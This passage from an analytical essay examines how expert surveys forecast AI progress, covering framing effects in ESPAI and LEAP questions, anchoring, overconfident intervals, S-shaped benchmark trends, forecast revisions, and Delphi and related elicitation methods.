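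Read literally, these definitions imply the opposite order from the forecasts. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and HLMI can't come before FAOL. HLMI also covers the many tasks people do that aren't part of any job. AI Impacts made this point about the 2016 answers, which put HLMI ten years before the automation of even a single occupation, AI researcher. The discrepancy should be wider still because FAOL requires only that the machines "could be built".

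The questions also differ in what surrounds them:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Stated assumption | Human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Earlier questions in the same block | None | Dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then for an occupation that the respondent expects to be among the last |
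| Horizons in the fixed-years version | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |

The mismatch in the last row began as a typing error in 2016 and later rounds kept it.

Grace and colleagues mention a possible cause of the gap, which is that the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) didn't tell researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did. This seems to be a small cause, because researchers would have to think disaster implausibly likely for it to explain the whole gap. In 2023 the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If researchers saw these as the same event, and the FAOL group gave a lower chance only because it allowed for disasters, then the chance of a disaster that halts progress within 20 years would have to be 1 − 2/30, or 93%. The 2016 medians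 for 20 years were 10% and 0.01%, which would require a 99.9% chance of disaster.

The earlier questions are a more likely cause of the difference between forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016, respondents who had just picked an occupation they expected to be among the last automated gave it 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation. For FAOL, the next question, they gave 50, 90 and 200. They seem to have carried their answer over almost unchanged. People who answered about HLMI had no such prompt, and may have pictured ordinary tasks rather than the hardest one they could think of.

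If that's right, the gap is largely a framing effect, but either answer could be the distorted one. Because the questions ask about "every" task or job, the date depends on the last one to be automated. The FAOL questions make respondents think about which one that will be, and a critic could fairly say that the HLMI question lets them skip this step.

The questions about tasks and occupations may also differ somewhat in meaning. In the discussion beneath Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a LEAP report author said that people can reasonably dispute whether automating tasks and automating occupations are equivalent. A job involves deciding what to do next and answering for the result, which some respondents may not count as "tasks". Adamczewski found that answers about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near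 100%, which could also mean that people read the question in different ways, although they may just disagree.

But it's hard to defend a gap of 69 years on these grounds. By definition, HLMI would be better than people at engineering, management and AI research, so it would also be better at building whatever was still needed to automate a complete job. A delay of some years is believable, but a gap this long looks as if the two groups were thinking about different things. Asking one new group about FAOL without the questions on occupations, and another about HLMI after those questions, would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the questions.

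### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The largest shift occurs with very small probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT, describes it in a survey of 912 college graduates, separate from the tournament's participants. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%, compared with 6% among the experts and 1% among superforecasters. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

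In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands tails (1 in 2), that lightning kills a person (1 in 300,000) and that a newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction, a factor of 750,000, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, a factor of 600,000.

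The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Both could anchor answers. A box for a percentage brings to mind numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of freak events makes odds of one in millions seem normal. Both medians were within a factor of three of the presidential example. It seems likely that many participants had no figure in mind until the question suggested one. If so, neither version recorded a settled belief. Giving the lightning example as 0.0003% and asking for a percentage would separate the two effects.

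The follow-up covered only the public sample. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the experts' high estimates were also just anchoring. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised staff, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would cut a 5% estimate to well under 0.1%.

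AI Impacts faces the same doubt about its own 5% median, and argues that a person who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This counters the idea that respondents are rounding, but it is less effective against anchoring, where respondents have no private number to round. AI Impacts also points out that if 5% stands for something tiny, it is unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% stand for.

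AI Impacts' best argument concerns people who have already thought about the subject. They have presumably come across other rare events, so if a few examples were enough to lower estimates sharply, theirs should be low. In ESPAI their estimates are, if anything, higher, although worry may have led them to the subject. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one demonstration of the effect, and that nobody has shown the lower estimates to be more reliable. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to run the experiment on AI researchers, which would cost very little compared with a survey of thousands.

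### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first report had a different problem: the published answer did not match the question. Panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress.

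The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning.

An example with two possible worlds, adapted from one by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, makes the difference concrete. An expert thinks there's a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, the expert expects 90 out of 100 panelists to say so. If it isn't, the expert expects 20 to choose "rapid" anyway, because the scenarios are open to interpretation. The expected share of votes is

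0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

An expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and answers the question correctly, should write 36%. In general, let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share that would choose "rapid" if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is guaranteed to equal *p* only if the whole panel would choose "rapid" when rapid progress happens and nobody would choose it otherwise.

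The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate panelists' beliefs from their answers. If every panelist had reasoned this way and expected the same votes, an average answer of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance on average. If they expected 10 mistaken votes instead of 20, it would imply 16%, so the published number is compatible with very different opinions about AI.

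Even 36% is the best answer only because LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 20% here because the expert thinks it 77% likely that the share will be 20%. Bouchard gave the example of a volcano. If someone is 51% sure that it will erupt, and every volcanologist will know whether it did, should that person predict that 100% of volcanologists will report an eruption, or 51%? Few panelists can have worked this out in the middle of a long survey, with three and a half pages of scenarios to read.

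At least one forecaster on the panel, David Mathers, misread the question. He had urged Bouchard to take the result seriously, but then realised he had thought the question asked for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He conceded that his mistake was decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The institute made a similar mistake in a footnote, which referred to the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

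The institute asked about votes because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives a result against which to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful answer about how colleagues will vote. Karger also said that this objection did not seriously affect any of the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it.

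These are good reasons to include a question that organisers can score, but they don't make its answer a probability. As titotal replied, a forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. This was only one of 18 questions, but it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

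By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the survey, has the same correction. The correction makes the description accurate but can't fix the data, because nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress.

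To fix this, titotal proposed asking several short questions. Panelists would give their own probability for each scenario, the chance that each scenario will win the most votes, and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Organisers can't score the first answer, but it is the one most readers want. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI already avoids half of the problem by asking for the probability of a majority vote rather than the size of the vote.

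### Testing a question before and after it goes out

AI Impacts tests drafts of its survey by asking people to say aloud what they think each question means as they answer it. This method, called a cognitive interview, is good at catching misreadings. If a panelist had looked at the LEAP scenarios and said "I'd put rapid progress at one in four," the problem would have been obvious immediately. But interviews would probably have missed the fixed-years effect, because each version of the question makes sense to someone who sees only that version.

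Randomly assigned variants of a question can reveal effects that interviews miss. The need for them also came up in a second dispute about the LEAP scenarios. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario described a good deal of progress and that panelists had no option for near-stagnation, which might have pulled all the answers upwards. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that "best matching" covers anything slower too. He also thought that if the slow scenario had seemed absurdly fast, more than 28% of the answers would have gone to it. Bouchard answered that a high figure could also be used to defend the question, as proof that panelists had seen through the framing, and that only a second version of the question would settle the matter. Bouchard is right about this, because if ESPAI had asked only about HLMI, the answers would not have revealed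 the 69-year gap.

Testing several wordings of a question divides the sample. ESPAI, with 2,778 respondents, is large enough for this, but splitting LEAP's 339 experts in two would leave about 170 for each version. LEAP's organisers tried adding a section to the scenarios on what AI could already do, but they had to weigh it against the burden that longer questions put on panelists, which also makes answers worse. They say LEAP includes its own experiments on framing.

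The variants also have to differ in the feature suspected of biasing the answers. ESPAI has three wordings of its question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for one wording and 5% for the other two, which AI Impacts cites as a sign that the result is robust. However, all three ask for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't resolve the doubt raised by the one-in-X experiment. Similarly, several wordings of a question without dates, such as whether general intelligence needs a brain-like design, could all contain the same loaded term, and comparing them wouldn't reveal its effect.

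Organisers who word a question in several ways should publish the answers to each version. Grace and colleagues do this for HLMI and FAOL, which Adamczewski would rather merge into a single curve, but their charts pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. The pooled HLMI date is 2047, which neither group produced, and there's no particular reason to expect the truth to lie between two biased answers. Adamczewski also found evidence that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the FAOL date, so most people who have heard of the survey know only its earlier forecast. A fairer short summary of the 2023 round would give HLMI as about 2040 or 2057, depending on the framing, and FAOL as 2116.

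## Errors in the experts' own judgement

Even a representative sample of researchers who understand the question can forecast badly. Their errors are hard to measure because doing so requires either forecasts whose target dates have passed or people who have answered more than once, and AI surveys have provided few of either.

### Intervals that are too narrow

To give a 90% interval, an expert names a low and a high value and is 90% sure that the truth lies between them. A researcher can test such intervals by collecting many of them for quantities that can be checked later, and counting how many contain the true value. If only 60% do, the intervals were too narrow and the expert was overconfident. Luck matters a lot with only ten intervals, because a perfectly calibrated expert has a 35% chance of catching all ten values and a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer.

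*Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes two common ways to ask experts for an interval. In the three-step format, experts give a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound, with the bounds set at percentiles such as the 5th and 95th. In the four-step format, experts choose their own bounds and then say how confident they are that the true value lies between them. Neither format eliminates overconfidence. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study that collected judgements from clinicians and policy specialists, reports a clear tendency for experts to give intervals that are too narrow. Its organisers asked for 80% intervals partly because experts are usually less overconfident with these.

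One test involved a quantity that could grow very fast, as AI capabilities can. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, participants gave 75% intervals for four outcomes, so a well-calibrated person's intervals should have contained three of them on average. The 93 experts' intervals contained an average of 1.82 outcomes (46%), and the 1,459 non-experts' contained 0.49 (12%). Non-experts who were good with numbers did little better, at 0.68, so the experts' advantage probably came from knowing the subject. All four questions concerned the same pandemic, and one surprise could put several outcomes outside their intervals, so the size of the error may not be the same for other subjects.

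Nobody can yet check forecast dates for HLMI against the outcome. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found general overconfidence in their case studies, but bold predictions are more likely to become famous, so the sample may be skewed. Todd reports that three of his own LEAP forecasts fell within his intervals and two missed, which is too few to judge anyone's calibration. A result from Zhang and colleagues, who asked about the long-run effects of human-level machines, is more telling. Of their respondents, 11% gave no chance to a neutral or bad outcome, a level of certainty that is hard to justify with any evidence.

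Disagreement among experts also suggests that their intervals may be too narrow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. Suppose that every expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width, and that their best guesses are scattered just as widely. A typical expert's 90% interval would then exclude about a quarter of colleagues' best guesses. If the pooled forecasts correctly reflect how uncertain the future is, the interval would contain the truth only about two-thirds of the time. Experts who know more than the others may be right to give narrower intervals, but that can't justify narrow intervals across the whole panel.

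Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 ESPAI respondents how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet individual forecasts for HLMI span many decades.

### Straight lines through S-shaped curves

Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model solves only the few easiest problems. As models improve, they start to solve the many problems of medium difficulty and scores rise quickly, then more slowly when only the hardest are left. Models may be improving steadily throughout, but the early part of the curve looks like a lack of progress.

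The steps look more even when the score is expressed as odds (solved problems divided by unsolved ones). A rise from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds, from 2/98 to 4/96, and a rise from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. On this measure the two steps are nearly the same size, although one adds two percentage points and the other ten. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate this in early 2025, when he would have equated a rise from 2% to 4% with one from 10% to 12%.

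The table compares a benchmark on which the odds double every year with the forecast of someone who drew a straight line through the first two scores.

| Year | Score if the odds double every year | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |
| 8 | 84% | 18% |

The straight line reaches 50% in year 24, but the real score passes 50% before year 6. A line that extends the rise between years 5 and 6 overestimates progress instead, reaching a perfect score before year 9, when the real score would be about 91%.

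Forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the XPT underestimated the scores on three benchmarks. But an S-shaped curve can't explain all of this. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. That implies that the odds would grow about 70-fold in four years. The score actually went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, a 23-fold rise in the odds in about nine months. At the pace Todd expected, the same rise would have taken three years. A forecaster who understood the shape of the curve but assumed that pace would still have been far too slow. Plotting past scores as odds would help people see a steady trend, but not foresee that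 it was about to speed up.

### Dates about twenty years away

AI researchers have a professional reason to predict success in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this idea on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

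But the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The data had no column for who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used apparently recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of its labels was "expert authority". This label covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted again by profession:

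| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the predictions still cluster, but experts' predictions no longer resemble those of outsiders. AGI researchers were four times as likely as people in the "others" group to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up that removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, leaving 65 entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 18 years earlier for AGI researchers than for other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, and they can't show whether working on AGI makes people optimistic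 or optimists choose to work on it.

The cluster is also weaker evidence of bias than it first appears, because any set of guesses has a most popular range and people like round numbers such as 20 and 25. It would be more suspicious if people always put AI the same number of years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction. The AI Impacts data do show almost no relation between when people made a prediction and how many years ahead they looked (a correlation of 0.13), but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. Predicting the same number of years ahead each time can also be rational. Someone who always sees a 3.4% chance of human-level AI in each coming year will always put the 50% date twenty years ahead. But that person would have learned nothing from the intervening research about how much work remained, which is a poor sign in an expert.

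Professional interest may also affect who makes public predictions. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, and in the rest there was little difference. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to announce, so the gap is a modest reason to survey researchers systematically instead of collecting their quotes.

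A related claim is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this to Pattie Maes, who reportedly compared predictions of uploading human minds to computers with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The dates matched, but nobody kept the data. The claim fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 predictors, and only 12 of them (22%) chose a date within five years of their expected death. The claim also implies that older people expect AI much sooner than younger people, but in the revised data the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, practically zero. The claim could still hold for mind uploading, which might save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

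AI Impacts suggested another way to test for wishful thinking, by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues included expected benefit in a statistical model of the dates 289 researchers forecast and found no significant effect. Wishful thinking therefore doesn't seem to be a major influence on these forecasts, although the analysis could have missed a small effect.

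### Three routes to human-level AI

ESPAI 2023 estimated when human-level AI would arrive in three ways. Answers to a direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a 50% chance within 24 years. Answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), which was asked about after questions on particular jobs, gave a 50% chance within 93 years. A projection from researchers' accounts of past progress in their own areas gave 19 years.

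In an appendix, Grace and colleagues say they calculated the projection by dividing the time a researcher had spent in the area by the fraction of the distance covered. Taken literally, this gives the total time from the year the researcher joined the area. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so the time remaining could be nearer 14 years than 19.

The projection assumes a constant speed, which probably overestimates the wait, since about 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. But the projection could also be too short, because 19 years is when the median area would reach human level. Half of the areas would take longer, and HLMI has to do every task. Grace and colleagues note that HLMI may not need every area, since some areas are methods, such as reinforcement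 learning, that could turn out to be unnecessary. The projection's apparent agreement with the direct HLMI forecast is only weak support for either, because the two measure such different things.

Armstrong and Sotala advise experts to break a hard question into parts, because this improves people's judgement. It doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In ESPAI, respondents gave the latest dates when they broke the problem down by job, for FAOL, and the earliest when they broke it down by research area, for the projection. The parts also have to be ones that the experts can judge, and AI researchers probably know the recent history of their own area better than they know surgeons' work.

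Experts may also overrate how hard their own kind of work is to automate. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. They may be right, because people know the hidden difficulties of their own profession, but their answers could also reflect vanity or a failure to imagine how hard other people's jobs are.

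Individual experts also contradict themselves. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave a lower probability that something would happen by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some had apparently split 100% among the three years. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between when researchers expected human-level machines and when they expected nearer milestones, such as a machine writing a bestselling novel. A general belief that AI is moving fast should affect both. Many respondents therefore seem to work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than report a settled view of AI progress.

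### Asking the same people again

A good forecaster revises a forecast when new evidence arrives and otherwise barely changes it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested whether experts do this by recontacting all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI survey, and could match old and new answers for 49 of them. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076.

A small delay would have been reasonable, since three years had passed without HLMI arriving. Someone who always expects it a fixed number of years ahead would have moved the date about three years later. The actual delay was fourteen years, even though AI had made considerable progress in the meantime. The most likely explanation is chance. The overall change was not statistically significant. It was significant among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but there was no sign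 of a change among those who named years (p = 0.86).

Researchers new to the survey in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 nearer milestones, even though the new questions required each milestone to be publicly achieved, not just feasible. Their forecast for a bestselling novel written by AI was about 25 years earlier. But their forecasts for human-level machines hardly differed from the 2016 group's.

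ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds came before and after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the two rounds, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. That could be reasonable if ChatGPT persuaded researchers that general ability was closer without changing their views on particular skills. It could also mean that forecasts of distant events depend heavily on the mood of the field.

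ESPAI draws a new sample for each round, so better evidence comes from a question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel twice, about nine months apart. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists assigned a probability to each level, which gives an expected level for each person. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

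These changes were in a sensible direction, since several benchmarks had risen faster than most panelists expected, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, moved further. It is harder to say whether either group moved far enough. If forecasters can predict that they will raise their forecast next year, they should raise it now, so a well-informed panel should revise up about as often as down. A single rise doesn't show that panelists reacted too slowly, but a series of rises over LEAP's three years would suggest it.

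Individual answers were less consistent than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. A whole level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. It's hard to see why 11% of participants would downgrade AI that much during nine months of rapid progress. Many of the large moves, in both directions, were probably noise from people who could not reproduce their earlier answer. Asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks, before much could have changed, would show how much of the movement was noise.

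## Delphi panels and other ways for experts to revise together

In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This is meant to let the people who know most about a question persuade the others, without anyone giving way merely because a colleague is senior or loud.

The RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts took the role of Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest. Nobody knows the true number, so the experiment showed that the method could produce agreement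 but not that the agreement was correct, and forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem.

### How a panel works

The organiser first recruits people with different knowledge so they can learn from each other. Traditionally, panelists answer open-ended questions in the first round. The facilitator, who runs the panel and handles all communication, then turns their answers into a list of specific questions. Many organisers now skip the open-ended round and write the specific questions themselves.

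Each panelist then answers the specific questions with numbers and gives reasons. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, which usually gives the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments without names. Panelists then keep or change their answers. In some versions, anyone whose answer stays outside the middle range has to explain why.

The organiser can repeat the cycle for a preset number of rounds, until answers barely change from one round to the next, or until enough panelists agree. The last rule is risky because it ends the discussion as soon as the answers appear to agree. It also fails to end the discussion when a panel has settled into two camps with nothing left to say to each other.

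Anonymity is meant to prevent deference. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can change position without embarrassment. Iteration lets people correct a misreading or a hasty guess. Controlled feedback means the facilitator decides what passes between panelists, so one talkative member can't take over and side issues don't distract from the question.

Revising together could have helped with some of the problems in AI surveys. The ESPAI respondents who dated HLMI never saw the answers of those who dated FAOL, so nobody had to explain a 69-year gap between the forecasts for two nearly identical events. A Delphi panel that forecast both would probably have noticed the discrepancy in its second round.

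### A narrower range with the same error

Suppose five experts forecast the best AI model's score on a benchmark at the end of the year. The actual score will be 80%. After the first round, the experts learn that their median forecast is 40%, and each moves halfway towards it.

| Expert | First forecast | Second forecast | First error (points) | Second error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 60 | 50 |
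| B | 30% | 35% | 50 | 45 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60% | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| E | 84% | 62% | 4 | 18 |
| Median forecast | 40% | 40% | 40 | 40 |

The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts has halved, from 64 points to 32, but the median is still 40 points too low. The experts' average error has grown slightly, from 34.8 points to 36.6, because D and E lost more accuracy by revising their forecasts than A and B gained.

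The panel does better if E knows about a new training method and describes it in the comments. If this convinces the other four to raise their forecasts to 45%, 50%, 65% and 70%, while E stays at 84%, the median becomes 65% and its error falls from 40 points to 15. The forecasts also span 39 points, more than in the table's second round. A Delphi panel improves a forecast when the better-informed members move less than the others. Panelists have to judge who is better informed from the written reasons, because the median doesn't show it.

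### The Sheffield method and the IDEA protocol

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, in which a small group of experts meets with a facilitator to agree on one answer. Each expert first writes down a private judgement, such as a median and a range. The facilitator shows everyone the judgements, and the experts discuss their differences. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. Because the observer is imaginary, an expert can accept the group's distribution without giving up a private opinion. The facilitator fits a curve and tells the group what it implies, so that they can object if, for example, it gives HLMI an implausibly high chance of arriving next year.

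The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), developed at the University of Melbourne, doesn't require experts to agree. They look into the question and each give a private estimate, often using the four-step format for intervals. They then see everyone's estimates without names, discuss the evidence, and each make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates.

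A Delphi panel suits a large or scattered group, since panelists can answer at any hour and never have to meet. The Sheffield method is better for an organisation that needs one distribution for each of a few important quantities, perhaps as inputs to a model, and can bring its experts together for a day. However, meeting brings back the status effects that anonymity removes, so the results depend heavily on whether the facilitator can restrain a dominant expert. The IDEA protocol lets experts discuss the question but keeps their final estimates private, so it suits an organiser who wants them to argue but doesn't want a compromise.

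Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns Delphi. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had answered alone in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong later gave 227 people ten factual questions and compared Delphi with face-to-face meetings, prediction markets and another structured format. The four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy overall, although Delphi was more accurate than averaging the participants' earlier estimates.

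Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2023) had five groups of five people use the IDEA protocol to judge whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The participants were right 84% of the time. All the groups used the protocol, so the result can't show how much that helped.

These results favour structured discussion over a single round of answers, but they all come from questions whose answers the researchers could look up or would soon learn. A panelist who knows a fact can often convince others of it, while it is much harder to demonstrate that human-level AI will take forty years.

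### Delphi studies of AI

Researchers have used Delphi panels on AI quite often, and a 2025 review by Ido Alon and colleagues covered 13 studies of AI's future. The aim isn't always a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi to identify what AI forecasting researchers should work on in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020). They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered four open questions. Four facilitators merged the replies into lists of research questions and methods and returned them for comment. Twelve of the 15 then rated each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

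The study used a Delphi panel's open round and summary but stopped there. Nobody revised a rating after seeing the others', which is the step that is supposed to improve judgement. Many ratings were also missing, and forecasting practitioners seemed overrepresented compared with researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that little work had compared the best judgemental methods on AI questions. They suggested running a Delphi panel of doctoral students on the same questions as an online forecasting platform, which would be a cheap way to start.

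A policy Delphi is used to find disagreement among experts rather than remove it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one on European AI governance, with 29 experts and two rounds in mid-2024. The organisers tested their questions at a round table in Brussels, then used the first round to find the issues that divided the panel most. They deliberately recruited experts from different groups, but the number of academics fell from eight in the first round to six in the second, which matters in a study this small.

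The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the risks of AI. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025. Panelists needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Some were invited, and others volunteered or heard about the study from colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Overall, 214 of the 272 panelists (79%) finished all three rounds.

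For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and the written comments. Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%.

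These figures are much higher than the XPT's, but they use a milder definition of "catastrophic": more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. The XPT asked about the death of over 10% of humanity. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk, many of whom presumably chose the field because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's specialization and self-nomination may both have raised the estimates. Discussion within such a panel can expose careless reasoning but still leaves out the views of people who never joined.

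The comments show that panelists engaged with each other. After reading the others' remarks on AI systems that work less well for some groups, one panelist pointed out that nobody had said whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. That ambiguity could lead people with the same beliefs to give different answers, and a single survey might never have revealed it.

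### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was a much more ambitious attempt to make experts learn from each other. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute.

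Participants in the tournament worked through four stages. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then joined mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's work before its members made their final forecasts. Each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. The tournament had 59 questions, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

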